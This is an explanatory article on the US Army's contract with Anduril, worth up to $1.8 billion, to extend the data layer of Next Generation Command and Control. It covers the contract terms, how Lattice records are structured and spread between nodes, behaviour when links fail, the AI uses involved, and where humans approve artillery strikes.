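# The US Army's $1.8 billion contract with Anduril for Next Generation Command and Control

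## The award and what it pays for

On 30 September 2026 the US Army awarded Anduril Industries, a defence technology company in Costa Mesa, California, a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion. The contract pays for extending the data layer of the Army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), beyond the two divisions that tested it. The data layer is the software that gives every NGC2 application access to the same battlefield information. The first stretch of work is worth $162.8 million and covers I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific. Anduril announced the award on 5 October, and Lawrence (2026) reported the terms the next day in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

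Command and control is how commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and direct their units. The term also covers the equipment they use. The Army has relied on separate systems, each for a single function such as artillery fire, logistics or airspace management. An officer planning an artillery strike needs to know what is flying in the area and whether the guns have shells, but these legacy systems, as the Army calls them, hold that information in different places. NGC2 is the programme to replace them with one connected set of hardware, software and data. The Army expects it to speed up commanders' decisions and the movement of units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

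NGC2 is a set of four layers that the Army collectively calls a "technology stack." The definitions here follow *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

- Transport is the radios and satellite links that move information between users.
- Infrastructure is the computers and storage on which everything else runs, some of it in the cloud and some able to work without a cloud connection.
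- Data is the common source from which applications draw information and to which they publish it.
- Applications are the tools that soldiers see and use, such as a shared map of terrain and enemy positions.

In October 2025 the Army reorganised the offices that run its battlefield networks so that each layer has its own programme manager, which helps explain why it funds the layers through separate awards. Reports of Anduril's new contract describe work on the data layer but do not mention the radios, satellite terminals and field computers that I Corps will also need. Most NGC2 money goes to that hardware. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, of which GAO counted $140 million for the data layer.

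The Army is buying applications under still other contracts. In mid-October it announced initial awards to nine companies, including General Dynamics Mission Systems, Onebrief and Rune Technologies, worth a total of $93.6 million over one year. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported that their products will run on top of the data layer that Anduril leads. Problems in that layer would therefore affect work well beyond Anduril's own contract.

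I Corps will get the common data baseline, the single version of the data layer that the Army chose for all units in June 2026. It rests on Lattice, Anduril's software platform. Palantir, a data-analysis company, contributes its Foundry software, and the software company Raft supplies registries of the available data and tools for converting it between formats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). A fourth company, Striveworks, also helped build the baseline, according to Ceder's *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). None of the press accounts gives the partners' shares of the $162.8 million or breaks the sum down into software licences, engineers' time and equipment.

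Palmer Luckey founded Anduril in 2017, and its early business included anti-drone and border-security work. Mathews (2026), writing in Fortune, saw March 2026 as a possible turning point for technology start-ups like Anduril. Until then the Pentagon had mostly given them small pilot projects. Now it was giving a select few of them roles in core missions, under fixed-price deals like those established contractors have long had.

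A division has very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, and a corps is the headquarters that commands several divisions. I Corps commands four, according to Anduril's announcement. The divisions' units may be thousands of miles apart, and they have to coordinate with the other services and allies and expect communications to fail for long stretches. Testing so far has been at the division level. Anduril's team equipped the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and a team led by Lockheed Martin equipped the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

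In July, the Army said it planned to begin with I Corps headquarters later in 2026, along with supporting units and several of the formations under it. Army officials told GAO that they would field equipment to I Corps and the 7th Infantry Division, and return to the 25th, during fiscal year 2027, which began the day after the award. Anduril's new contract starts with I Corps, but III Armored Corps, at Fort Hood in Texas, had already begun receiving what Lawrence calls the basic layers of NGC2 in September. That fits a plan GAO describes, under which the Army would start replacing older transport and infrastructure equipment at the end of fiscal year 2026.

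### The ceiling and the money behind it

The $1.8 billion is a ceiling, the most the contract can pay if the Army orders everything it allows. The base period is the work the Army has already ordered. Options are later work that the Army may order or let lapse without breaking the contract. According to McMiler (2026), in *Army Taps Anduril for Up to $1.8B NGC2 Data Layer Rollout*, Anduril said that options make up the whole difference between the base period and the ceiling.

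The base period accounts for about 9% of the $1.8 billion ceiling. The other 91%, about $1,637 million, depends on options that the Army has not committed to exercising, and would pay for roughly ten more pieces of work the size of the I Corps one. If the Army used the full ceiling, spending would average $360 million a year, a little over two and a half times what it requested for the data layer in fiscal year 2026.

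How steep the climb would be depends on the length of the base period, and none of the accounts of the award gives it. Suppose it is one year. Then spending starts slightly above the 2026 request, and the four remaining years would have to average about $409 million to reach the ceiling. If the base period is two years, spending starts at about $81 million a year, and the last three years would have to average about $546 million. Those are quite different programmes. (The five years, counted from the date of the award, also end a year before the Army's tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, so even a fully used contract might not see the job through.)

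Obligated money is the sum the government has legally committed itself to pay, and it can be much smaller than a contract's ceiling. On 29 September, the day before the NGC2 award, military officials announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the government had obligated $50 million of that, less than 1%, and that the rest depended on Congress funding it in the new fiscal year. The Pentagon also raised the ceiling of an Air Force contract with Anduril, for a network linking sensors that track objects in space, from $99.7 million to $200 million. It obligated no money at the time, according to the notice in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*.

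None of the published accounts gives the sum obligated for the NGC2 award. It could be the whole $162.8 million or a small part of it. Either is possible because an award signed on 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year, can draw on money from the year that is ending or wait for the next appropriation, as most of the counter-drone money must.

The contract type is also missing, which affects who carries the risk. Under a firm-fixed-price contract the company absorbs an overrun, while under a cost-reimbursement contract the government pays for most or all of it. The award might also be an other transaction agreement, a flexible form outside ordinary procurement rules that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The word "contract" in the press reports doesn't rule this out, because Defense News (2025) used the same word for Anduril's prototype award of July 2025, which was an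 other transaction agreement.

Lawrence, Ceder and McMiler cite no Pentagon notice of the award, which would be the obvious place to look for these details, and a search for one found none. The Pentagon publishes a daily list of contracts worth $7.5 million or more, such as the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts for Aug. 20, 2026* (2026), and the NGC2 base period alone is worth more than twenty times that threshold. The notice for the space-sensor network, for example, gave the kind of contract, the places of work, the expected completion date and the fact that no money was yet committed.

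The published terms come from Anduril's own announcement, which Targeted News Service carried on 6 October. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Army had nothing to add. There is no particular reason to doubt the numbers, since the Army had an opportunity to correct them and did not, but it has not confirmed them either. The public accounts also omit the details that would show how firmly the Army has committed itself.

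### The $20 billion enterprise contract

The Army had already awarded Anduril a far larger enterprise contract on 13 March 2026, worth up to $20 billion over ten years, with a five-year base period and an option for five more. Under an enterprise contract, the two sides agree on prices and terms once, and government offices then place orders as needed.

The Army wanted a single framework because the Pentagon had been managing more than 120 separate procurement actions for Anduril's commercial products. The U.S. Army (2026) expected volume discounts, negotiations shortened by weeks, and an end to the mark-ups the government paid when it bought Anduril's products through another contractor. It also said the $20 billion was the maximum potential value, "not an obligated amount".

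An Anduril official called the deal an "ordering guide" for the company's products, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says New $20 Billion Army Enterprise Deal Is An 'Ordering Guide'*. The first order was for $87.7 million, less than half of one per cent of the deal's $20 billion ceiling. It was also for Lattice, but as a command system for shooting down drones rather than for NGC2.

Unlike the NGC2 award, the enterprise contract appeared in the Pentagon's daily list, with funding to be set in each order, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Army has also published its justification for buying from Anduril without competition. According to *Anduril Enterprise Contract (EC)* (2026), a summary on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, the Army asked whether other companies could meet the requirement, received no qualified response, and concluded that no other vendor could supply Anduril's full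 range of products. Another company was unlikely to meet a requirement defined by Anduril's own products. The contract is firm-fixed-price. In its March announcement, the Army promised that the framework would not replace competition on future programmes.

The NGC2 award may well be an order under this framework. When the Army picked Anduril to lead the data layer in June, the selection fell under the enterprise contract and came with no dollar amount, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). An order in September would be the natural way to add one. HigherGov's summary also describes the framework as the "primary vehicle" for all current and future purchases of Anduril's commercial products, and the Pentagon's notice lists Lattice among them. The earlier contest with Lockheed Martin would not rule out such an order, because orders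 can follow from a competition that Anduril has won.

McMiler, however, lists the $20 billion enterprise contract as other Army work that the new award adds to, and neither Lawrence nor Ceder connects the two. The Army did not mention the enterprise contract either when it announced its June choice. HigherGov's record of that contract, *W9128Z26DA001*, cannot settle the question because it was last updated on 13 March 2026 and lists no obligated money or orders. The new award seems more likely to be an order under the enterprise contract, but this is an inference.

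If the award is an order, the $1.8 billion is part of the $20 billion and could use up 9% of it, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice. Fixed prices would presumably also apply, so Anduril would bear the cost of overruns. If the Army instead signed a separate contract or continued the prototype agreement in some form, the $1.8 billion is in addition to the $20 billion, and the pricing terms are unknown.

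### From prototype to corps

A much smaller agreement led to the $1.8 billion contract. In July 2025 the Army committed $99.6 million over 11 months for Anduril and its partners to build an NGC2 prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The agreement covered hardware, software and applications on a common data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). It was an other transaction agreement. GAO explains that the Pentagon may use such agreements for prototype projects directly relevant to the effectiveness of military personnel and their equipment, and that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government buying, does not govern them.

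The prototype grew out of a March 2025 experiment at Fort Irwin, California, where one battalion and its higher headquarters used an early version. The corps contract followed about eighteen months later. The prototype agreement cost about $9 million a month, but that rate is a poor guide to the price of later work because it covered all the layers in one division, while the new award pays for the data layer in a corps.

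Lockheed Martin's parallel agreement was narrower. It provided $26 million over at most 16 months and concentrated on the data layer for the 25th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). Lockheed Martin's software was to run on newer radios, satellite antennas and other equipment that the division already had from C2 Fix, a stopgap effort that the Army describes as a down payment on NGC2. Because the two agreements did not both cover complete systems, the difference in price is weak evidence of which company was cheaper.

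Some of these events appear out of order in the news coverage. On 13 October 2026, Ceder placed Anduril's prototype award after Project Convergence Capstone 6 (PC-C6), the Army's ten-day test of NGC2 with a whole division in July 2026. The next day, Ceder wrote that a May 2026 exercise took place "shortly after" the July one. The Army's own pages and a July 2025 Defense News story place the prototype award a full year before PC-C6.

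- **18 July 2025:** The Army announces the $99.6 million prototype agreement with Anduril's team.
- **2 September 2025:** The Army announces the $26 million agreement with Lockheed Martin's team.
- **13 March 2026:** Anduril receives the enterprise contract, worth up to $20 billion.
- **22 June 2026:** The Army announces the common data baseline, with Anduril as lead.
- **July 2026:** PC-C6 takes place at Fort Irwin, and on 29 July the Army declares NGC2 ready to scale.
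- **20 August 2026:** GAO publishes its audit, which recommends a detailed fielding schedule and a cost estimate for the whole effort.
- **30 September 2026:** The Army awards Anduril the contract worth up to $1.8 billion. The company announces it on 5 October.
- **Mid-October 2026:** The Army announces the nine application contracts, and delivery of NGC2 software to I Corps is under way.

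## How the shared data layer works and what AI does on it

In NGC2's four layers, applications need data, the software that shares the data needs computers to run on (the infrastructure layer), and the computers need radios or satellites to reach each other (the transport layer). Of the Army's $3.3 billion request for fiscal year 2026, $1.742 billion was for transport, $1.211 billion for infrastructure and $215 million for applications, according to GAO.

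### From the radios up

The transport layer starts with the radios that soldiers and vehicles carry. These radios form a mobile ad hoc network, in which each radio relays traffic for its neighbours, so a unit doesn't need a fixed tower. High-frequency radios and satellite antennas cover longer distances, and other radios connect ground units with aircraft. Some satellite links are protected against jamming. The U.S. Army also lists private 5G, a mobile-phone network that a unit runs for its own use.

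A unit needs several kinds of link because each has different weaknesses. A jammer that blocks one may not affect another, and any transmission can reveal the sender's position. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division during the trials, told companies in January 2026 that a commander might choose low-orbit satellites or 5G depending on the battlefield. He wanted tools to inform that choice and commanders to take the risk themselves (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*).

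In the infrastructure layer, computers at the tactical edge (with units in the field) must keep working when they can't reach the cloud. Anduril makes an edge computer called Voyager. According to the company's own account of Ivy Sting 5, an exercise the 4th Infantry Division held in March, in February 2026 it built one Voyager every hour and refitted a brigade's combat vehicles in ten days. Anduril also put Lattice on computers already inside the division's main battle tanks and its Strykers, which are wheeled armoured vehicles. Using existing computers could save money, since new ones for every vehicle are expensive.

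Ceder reported that by May, when the division held a larger exercise called Ivy Mass, the system had grown to more than 160 edge computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications.

Applications are the top layer. Artillery soldiers use the Artillery Execution Suite, and soldiers on foot use the Android Team Awareness Kit, which runs on a phone or tablet. The nine companies that won application contracts in October are together supposed to cover six areas of Army work, including artillery fire, intelligence and supply.

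### One record for each thing on the battlefield

Lattice stores everything that matters to a commander as records in a single format, which Anduril calls entities. Anduril's *Entities overview*, part of its documentation for outside programmers, describes three kinds. An asset is something that an operator or a connected system controls, such as a drone or a radar. A track is something that sensors have detected and friendly forces do not directly control, such as an aircraft or a person. A geo-entity is a point or shape on the map, such as an airfield or a zone that drones must stay inside.

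This documentation covers Lattice in general, and the Army may have set up its NGC2 version differently.

A record is a set of fields, most of them optional. Every record needs a unique identifier, a marker showing whether it is live, an expiry time and the name of the program that created it. A useful record of an enemy vehicle would add its position, type and "disposition" (friendly, neutral, hostile and so on). A radar that has fixed an object's position but can't classify it can still publish a record with the type left blank. Anduril tells programmers that their code has to handle missing fields.

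The expiry time keeps old sightings from piling up on the map. In Anduril's sample track of an aircraft, the record expires five minutes after it is created unless an update extends it. Map features such as airfields can stay indefinitely.

One reason to use a single format is that it requires fewer translations. If ten systems have to exchange data and each has its own format, connecting every pair directly takes 45 links, each with its own translation. With a shared format, each system needs only one translation, for a total of ten, and an eleventh system adds one more instead of ten. Anduril likewise says the Army can add a sensor or weapon without rebuilding what lies underneath. How easily another company could take over the shared part depends instead on who controls its interfaces.

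Programs that share a data format can still use different terms for the same thing. Lattice's map has an icon for "CESSNA 172", but it shows a generic aircraft if a program writes only "CESSNA", because the text has to match exactly. The same kind of mismatch would be a more serious problem in a field that an artillery application uses to filter targets.

### How records spread

Programs on Lattice can share records without sending them to each other directly. A program publishes a record to its local node, the nearest computer running Lattice, and any program that needs such records subscribes to them. A vehicle, a command post or even a single soldier can be a node. A new subscriber first receives every live record that matches its request, then each change as it happens, according to Anduril's *StreamEntityComponents* reference page. The connection can also carry regular "heartbeat" messages,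 so the subscriber's software can detect that the link has failed if they stop.

The nodes then copy records among themselves. An earlier, longer version of Anduril's *Entities overview* explains that administrators can choose which records go to which nodes, and that the nodes' maps "eventually" become consistent. In computer science, this means that two commanders' maps may differ at any moment but will match if the links hold and no new updates arrive.

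Messages can arrive late or out of order, so Lattice needs a rule for which version of a record to keep. It accepts an update only if the update's source timestamp is later than the stored record's, according to Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a page on a code library for Lattice. This rule relies on accurate clocks. If a sensor's clock ran ten minutes fast and somebody then corrected it, Lattice would reject the sensor's updates to its existing records for the next ten minutes. Clock errors are a realistic risk because many military devices take their time from GPS, which enemies try to jam.

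The program that publishes a record owns it, and other programs can't edit or delete it. For certain fields, however, a person or another program can place an override on top of the original value. In Anduril's example, an operator marks a track as hostile under the unit's standing procedures. The override then spreads to the other nodes like any other change.

Before NGC2, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office bought Lattice Mesh, the part of the platform that copies records between nodes, so that frontline units could share data without relaying it through a central headquarters (Breaking Defense, 2024).

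### How much the network has to carry

Position reports are small enough for fairly poor links. Suppose each of the 2,500 devices at Ivy Mass sends a 200-byte report every ten seconds. The total is 400 kilobits a second (2,500 × 200 × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds), not counting the extra data that networks need for addressing, encryption and resending lost messages. A single compressed video stream from a drone, at an assumed 2 megabits a second, would take five times as much.

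Two hundred bytes may be too low. Anduril's sample record of an aircraft runs to more than 600 characters in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. Lattice nodes communicate with each other in a compact binary format, which saves 30–50% according to Anduril's *Building with Lattice*. A record would still take up about 320 to 450 bytes. If every device sent a full record each time, the total would be roughly 640 to 900 kilobits a second, still less than half the data rate of the one video stream.

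Delivering the reports takes more bandwidth than collecting them, so which devices receive each report matters more than the size of a record. If the network sent every report separately to every device, it would have to carry those 400 kilobits 2,500 times over, which is a gigabit a second and far too much for battlefield radios. If each device received reports from only the fifty nearest others, it would receive 8 kilobits a second. Real networks fall between the two, because one radio broadcast can reach many receivers.

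Lattice limits traffic in several ways. Administrators can filter the data, and a subscriber can request only the fields it needs, such as position without description, as Anduril explained when it added the feature. Unmanned Airspace's *DoD CDAO awards production agreement to Anduril to deliver Edge Data Mesh* adds that Lattice Mesh prioritises data paths so that critical data moves efficiently. Video is harder to send over a weak link, so a unit might have to rely on a track and a still picture, which gives the person who approves an attack less information.

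### When a link fails and comes back

If jamming cuts a battalion off from the rest of its division, its nodes still have their own copies of the records and can keep exchanging new ones over whatever local radios work. Anduril's *Principles* calls this approach "local-first" and tells programmers to assume that the network may be intermittently unavailable. Records from outside the battalion stop updating and expire one by one.

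When the link returns, the two sides exchange records, and records with later time stamps replace earlier ones, so their maps match again. The Lattice service that manages these records holds only the current state of the battlefield. A headquarters that was out of contact for an hour would learn from this service where an enemy tank is now, but not where it had been.

Both sides may also have spotted the same tank during the break and given it different identifiers. The map shows two tanks until Lattice's correlation software matches the tracks. If one operator marked a track hostile and another marked it neutral, both overrides will spread, and Anduril's overview doesn't explain which prevails.

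The documentation also describes two ways a unit in the field could lose data. A program can publish records one at a time and get a confirmation for each, or it can stream them without waiting. Streaming is faster, but if the connection drops, the messages still in the queue are lost. If Lattice restarts, it does not restore any record that a program hasn't republished in the previous five minutes, including records that are supposed to last indefinitely. A no-fly zone that someone drew once by hand could therefore disappear from a computer that reboots. Another node might still have a copy, but a cut-off unit can reach fewer nodes.

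### Older formats, the cloud and the partner companies

The Army will run old and new equipment side by side for years, so the data layer has to translate messages from older systems. Some legacy systems will be retired and others will be connected to NGC2. For the connected ones, a converter reads each message in the old format and writes a Lattice record.

An older artillery system might give a target's position as a map-grid reference and its type as a numerical code. The converter would turn the grid reference into latitude and longitude, look up the code, and add an identifier and an expiry time. Some of this takes judgement, such as deciding how long a sighting of a parked truck stays valid when the old message has no expiry time. Information with no matching field may get lost. The converter also has to work in reverse so that crews still using the old system can receive their orders.

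Raft supplies the tools for this conversion. Its registries list the available data and services, so a programmer can find which system holds fuel levels, for example. Raft also handles federation, which generally means letting users search several databases as if they were one. Translation was still unfinished in early 2026. According to GAO, an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February listed streamlining translation among the subjects for later tests.

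Palantir's Foundry is the cloud side of the data layer. *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization* (Bennet, 2026) describes Foundry as built around an ontology, a model of real things and the connections between them. It might link a howitzer to its battery, its crew, its repair history and the depot that sends its shells. The Army calls Lattice and Foundry together an "edge-to-cloud data mesh" but has not said in its announcements which data each holds. Since Lattice's record service keeps no history, Foundry is a natural place for past movements and for large stores of supply and maintenance data. If that is how the Army uses it, a unit that loses its connection to the cloud would keep its live map but lose access to much of this data.

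Striveworks' part is less clear. Ceder does not say what the company contributed to the common data baseline, and the U.S. Army left Striveworks out of the June announcement. Its main product is software for deploying machine-learning models and monitoring how well they work. It probably does the same in NGC2, but this is a guess based on its other business.

### An artillery mission, step by step

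The mission below is hypothetical. It applies the functions described in Anduril's documentation to an ordinary artillery task.

1. A drone's camera picks up a vehicle behind a ridge. Recognition software labels it a possible vehicle and publishes a track to the nearest node, with a position, a time and an expiry five minutes ahead.
2. The nodes copy the track across the brigade. It appears on a scout's tablet, at a battalion command post and in the artillery application, all of which subscribe to tracks in that area.
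3. An intelligence sergeant looks at the drone's picture, recognises an enemy rocket launcher and marks the track as hostile. This change spreads in the same way.
4. The artillery application combines the track with other records, such as the positions of the guns, the shells they have left, nearby friendly units and aircraft overhead. It proposes a battery and a number of shells.
5. An officer with the authority to order the attack checks the proposal and approves it, changes it or turns it down.
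6. On approval, the application creates a task and sends it to the battery's fire direction centre. Soldiers there work out the direction and angle for the guns, and a gun crew receives the order and fires.
7. The battery updates the task as it goes and closes it as completed or failed. The drone looks again to see whether the launcher is destroyed.

Lattice also has a standard format for tasks. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a task's recipient can be a machine, a group or a person, and each task records who created it and who last changed it. Nobody can update a task after it closes, so a second round of firing would presumably need a new task. "Completed" means that the battery did what the task required, but the drone or a soldier with binoculars still has to establish whether the shells hit anything.

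On the legacy systems, soldiers might have to read a target's coordinates off one screen and type them into another, possibly several times. Much of the time NGC2 is supposed to save comes from removing that step, which should also prevent some typing errors.

The 4th Infantry Division tried nearly the whole sequence at Ivy Sting 5. A special operations unit identified a target and passed it to Army systems, where Lattice software offered several possible responses. A commander chose one, and the target data went to a Marine Corps rocket launcher. Anduril says nobody had to re-enter the data by hand.

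The drone step is the weakest so far. Artillery soldiers used Lattice to feed aerial surveillance into NGC2 at Ivy Sting 5, according to a photo caption in Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. But at PC-C6 in July, soldiers used new drones that weren't connected to NGC2 at the time, Lawrence reported. When a drone isn't connected, someone has to watch a separate screen and report what it shows, which brings back retyping at the first step of the mission.

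### The same mission with headquarters cut off

If the brigade loses its satellite and commercial links, it also loses its connection to division headquarters, but the drone, the command post and the guns can still reach each other by local radio.

The first three steps go ahead as before. At the fourth, the artillery application has local records but receives nothing new from outside. It shows the brigade's own guns but may have no current information about the division's longer-range rockets, and it couldn't send them a task anyway. If the launcher is beyond the range of the brigade's guns, the mission has to wait.

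Gaps in the aircraft data are more dangerous. If aircraft tracks expire after five minutes, as in Anduril's sample, those that came through headquarters will disappear from the brigade's map five minutes after the link fails, even if the aircraft are still there. An officer who doesn't realise the feed is down could assume the sky is clear and fire through the path of a friendly helicopter. The heartbeat messages would let an application display a warning, but its designers have to build one and soldiers have to notice it.

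The fifth step depends on the Army's rules. If an officer at division headquarters holds the power to approve this attack, the mission stops, however well the software works. It can continue only if the division's commander has already delegated that power to someone in the brigade. Units would have to settle this before a battle, especially in I Corps, where formations are so far apart.

If an officer in the brigade approves the task, the battery receives it over the local network and fires. The results reach headquarters when the link returns. By then the division may have used another drone to spot the same launcher and fired its own rockets at it.

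The Army tried a version of this at Ivy Sting 5, removing satellite and commercial communications and cutting one unit's connection to higher headquarters. According to Anduril, records continued to flow locally, and the division completed an electronic-warfare targeting and fires sequence from start to finish. This is good evidence that the mesh doesn't depend on a central server, but Anduril's account omits how long the unit was cut off and how long the maps took to match again once it reconnected.

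A complete break is also, in some ways, easier to handle than an intermittent or very slow link, because a poor link makes the nodes decide repeatedly what to send first. The Army's evaluation of the exercise before Ivy Sting 5 found the radios and satellite links resilient but noted that the exercise had not fully stressed them. GAO reported that the evaluation left the behaviour of the data layer and the cloud over degraded links for later tests.

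### What the AI does

Public descriptions of NGC2 are much vaguer about AI than about the data layer. The Army says every level from soldier to corps can run AI, and press reports describe Lattice as the platform that connects AI models with everything else. Neither statement explains what the models do.

Object recognition is the best-established use of AI on Lattice. Anduril says its early Sentry towers ran computer vision on site, picking out suspected threats from camera images without a human operator. The same approach suits a drone with a weak data link, because the drone can send a short record instead of video. Software also correlates tracks by comparing reports from a radar, a camera and a radio detector to work out whether the sensors have detected one vehicle or three.

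The next step is matching targets to weapons, and the clearest example in NGC2 is the software at Ivy Sting 5 that offered a commander several responses. Anduril does not say how the software produces those options. Much of the work may not really be AI, since checking whether a target is in range and whether a battery has shells is arithmetic. Ranking ten possible attacks by likely effect is harder, and a learned model might help with it.

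Anduril says programmers could add services to Lattice such as language translation, or generative AI that writes summaries of the tracks on a map. The examples don't show that a division has used either one. According to Walker, Ellis has said that AI-assisted modelling tools help his staff think through problems. The Army's evaluators saw "advancements" in AI and machine learning at the exercise in early 2026, but GAO's summary of their findings gives no error rates.

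The AI models also need updating. A model that recognises vehicles in the Colorado desert may do badly in a Philippine forest, or after an enemy changes its camouflage. The Army then needs a new version on every edge computer, including those that are out of contact, so two units may label the same vehicle differently for a time. Using two contractors adds to this inconsistency. According to the U.S. Army, Anduril is responsible for tailoring algorithms to the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin to the 25th, although both divisions will share one data layer.

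### Which decisions stay with people

In the accounts so far, people decide whether to attack. A commander chose the response at Ivy Sting 5, and Ellis wanted commanders to weigh the risk even when choosing a radio link. Alex Miller, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, has called AI a means for commanders, not an end in itself.

Lattice itself doesn't require this, however. According to Anduril, an operator or a program can create an override, which can mark a track as hostile. A program can also create a task, and a machine can receive it. The Army puts the officer in step five through its orders and the way it sets up the software. Neither the Army's June and July announcements nor Anduril's account of Ivy Sting 5 describes those settings, including which fields a program may change by itself and whether an approving officer can see how confident the model was or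 who marked the target hostile.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for that judgment or list the information they must see. With some exceptions, the directive also requires senior officials to review any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and before fielding. An application that proposes an artillery mission and waits for an officer to approve it is not such a weapon, but it would probably become part of one if a unit connected it to an automatic launcher and removed the approval step.

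Those details matter because people under time pressure tend to go along with a machine. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its human operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. Artillery crews usually have longer, and an officer may be able to ask for another look from the drone.

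But NGC2 is meant to shorten that time, and the U.S. Army says it lets soldiers attack more targets in less time. An officer who receives six proposals an hour has ten minutes to review each, while one who receives sixty has a minute, about what the Patriot crew had. The Army could add more approving officers or let software handle the routine checks. Otherwise, each approval becomes a weaker check as the rest of the system gets faster.

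## The case for fielding now

Army leaders have argued for fielding NGC2 now in articles, speeches and press conferences since 2025. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Each legacy system serves one function and does not share its data, so staffs waste time moving information by hand.
2. Large, fixed command posts are easy to find and destroy.
3. The side that decides faster wins.
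4. Software improves through use, so waiting for a finished product costs more than fielding an unfinished one.

They conclude that the Army should give NGC2 to more units now and fix it as those units use it. Anduril's point about avoiding rebuilds supports this, since a sensor or weapon the Army connects before the common data layer exists may have to be reconnected later.

### Old systems and large headquarters

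Ellis (2025) made the fullest version of the case in *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control*, shortly before he took command of the 4th Infantry Division. He wrote that the Army has plenty of data, but that it sits in separate programs, in a platoon sergeant's notebook or on a piece of cardboard. Staffs have to extract it, translate it, use it in another system and then translate it back.

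Retired General James Mingus, a former vice chief of staff of the Army, and two co-authors count seventeen separate battle command systems. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, they say leaders spend most of their time reconciling data feeds and repairing links. They cite no measurement for "most", but the complaint is old and hard to dispute. Lieutenant General Bruce Crawford, then the Army's chief information officer, told Congress in 2017 that the network was neither simple nor intuitive and relied heavily on company technicians (House Armed Services Committee, *The Army's Tactical Network Modernization Strategy*, 2018).

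The older network also helps explain why command posts stay in one place. Its first version, which the Army began fielding in 2004, gave units data, voice and video only when they had stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) Program*. That was tolerable on the bases of Iraq and Afghanistan. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that in Ukraine, even a small radio signal can bring an attack by drones or other weapons within minutes. A headquarters that needs an hour to pack up can't move in time to escape such an attack.

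The vulnerability of command posts is a better argument for the new antennas, radios and small computers the Army is buying elsewhere than for Anduril's data layer. Shared data helps, because staff officers who see the same records don't have to sit in the same tent. Ellis wants commanders to be able to split a command post between vehicles, a building and a line of trees. But those scattered groups still have to transmit to each other, and software alone doesn't hide a transmission.

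### Speed in battle and speed in buying

Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, argued in July that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest wins. He also said that the biggest risk to national defence was "not moving fast enough". The need for speed in battle is a reason to speed up procurement only if a major war could come before a more cautious programme would deliver.

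That assumption may be right, but the U.S. Army gave no date or probability for it when publishing his remarks. If war came in 2028, a corps with an unfinished NGC2 might do much better than one with seventeen separate systems, but a year spent on further testing would matter far less if war came in 2038.

A faster decision gives a commander no advantage if it is based on a wrong position report. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said a commander still has to understand the fight before acting on it.

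The claim about software is easier to defend. AFCEA's *The Never-Ending Journey To Revolutionize Command and Control* reported that Army officials say they will never fully finish the data-centred design, because conditions keep changing. If so, the Army can't wait for a finished product and must decide which faults it can accept in the version it fields. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'* reported that Michael Obadal, the under secretary, told companies in January that "requirements get tested" in trials with real divisions rather than on paper.

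The argument for learning through use is stronger where faults cost less to correct. A software fix to the data layer can be copied to every unit at little extra cost, although each unit has to install it and perhaps retrain. Correcting a fault in a radio means repairing or replacing every radio. Transport and infrastructure made up 89% of the Army's NGC2 request for fiscal year 2026, so the layers that are cheapest to correct account for the smallest share of the request.

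### C2 Fix, the interim upgrade

The Army updated some units' equipment while it developed NGC2. By September 2024 it was working on both C2 Fix, for the near term, and C2 Next, which became NGC2, for the longer term (DefenseScoop, 2024). C2 Fix was the Army's immediate response to lessons from the war in Ukraine.

It is mainly a package of hardware. According to GAO, it consisted of 19 technologies as of April 2025, most of them commercial. Tethered drones lift antennas so that radios can reach over hills. Soldiers carry Nett Warrior handheld devices that show what is happening around them, and interface kits let different kinds of radio communicate. It also includes antennas for low-orbit and geostationary satellites. Commercial software provides a shared map until NGC2 replaces that software.

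The 25th Infantry Division and the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions received C2 Fix, as did the 3rd Brigade Combat Team of the 10th Mountain Division, which took it to an exercise in Bavaria in early 2025. *Army's new light brigades advance C2 transformation* (Bailey, 2025) describes how the brigade's command posts could connect to low-orbit satellites within minutes of stopping, and how soldiers on foot used pocket 4G hotspots to send positions and messages. The brigade was working under divisions without C2 Fix, so the Army had to add software for voice calls and chat between them. I Corps may have the same problem while some of its units have NGC2 and others don't.

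C2 Fix is a partial start on NGC2 because some of its equipment, including the satellite antennas, carries over. Early trials of C2 Fix also exposed hardware weaknesses, such as commercial kits that needed strengthening and waterproofing for mud and dense forest.

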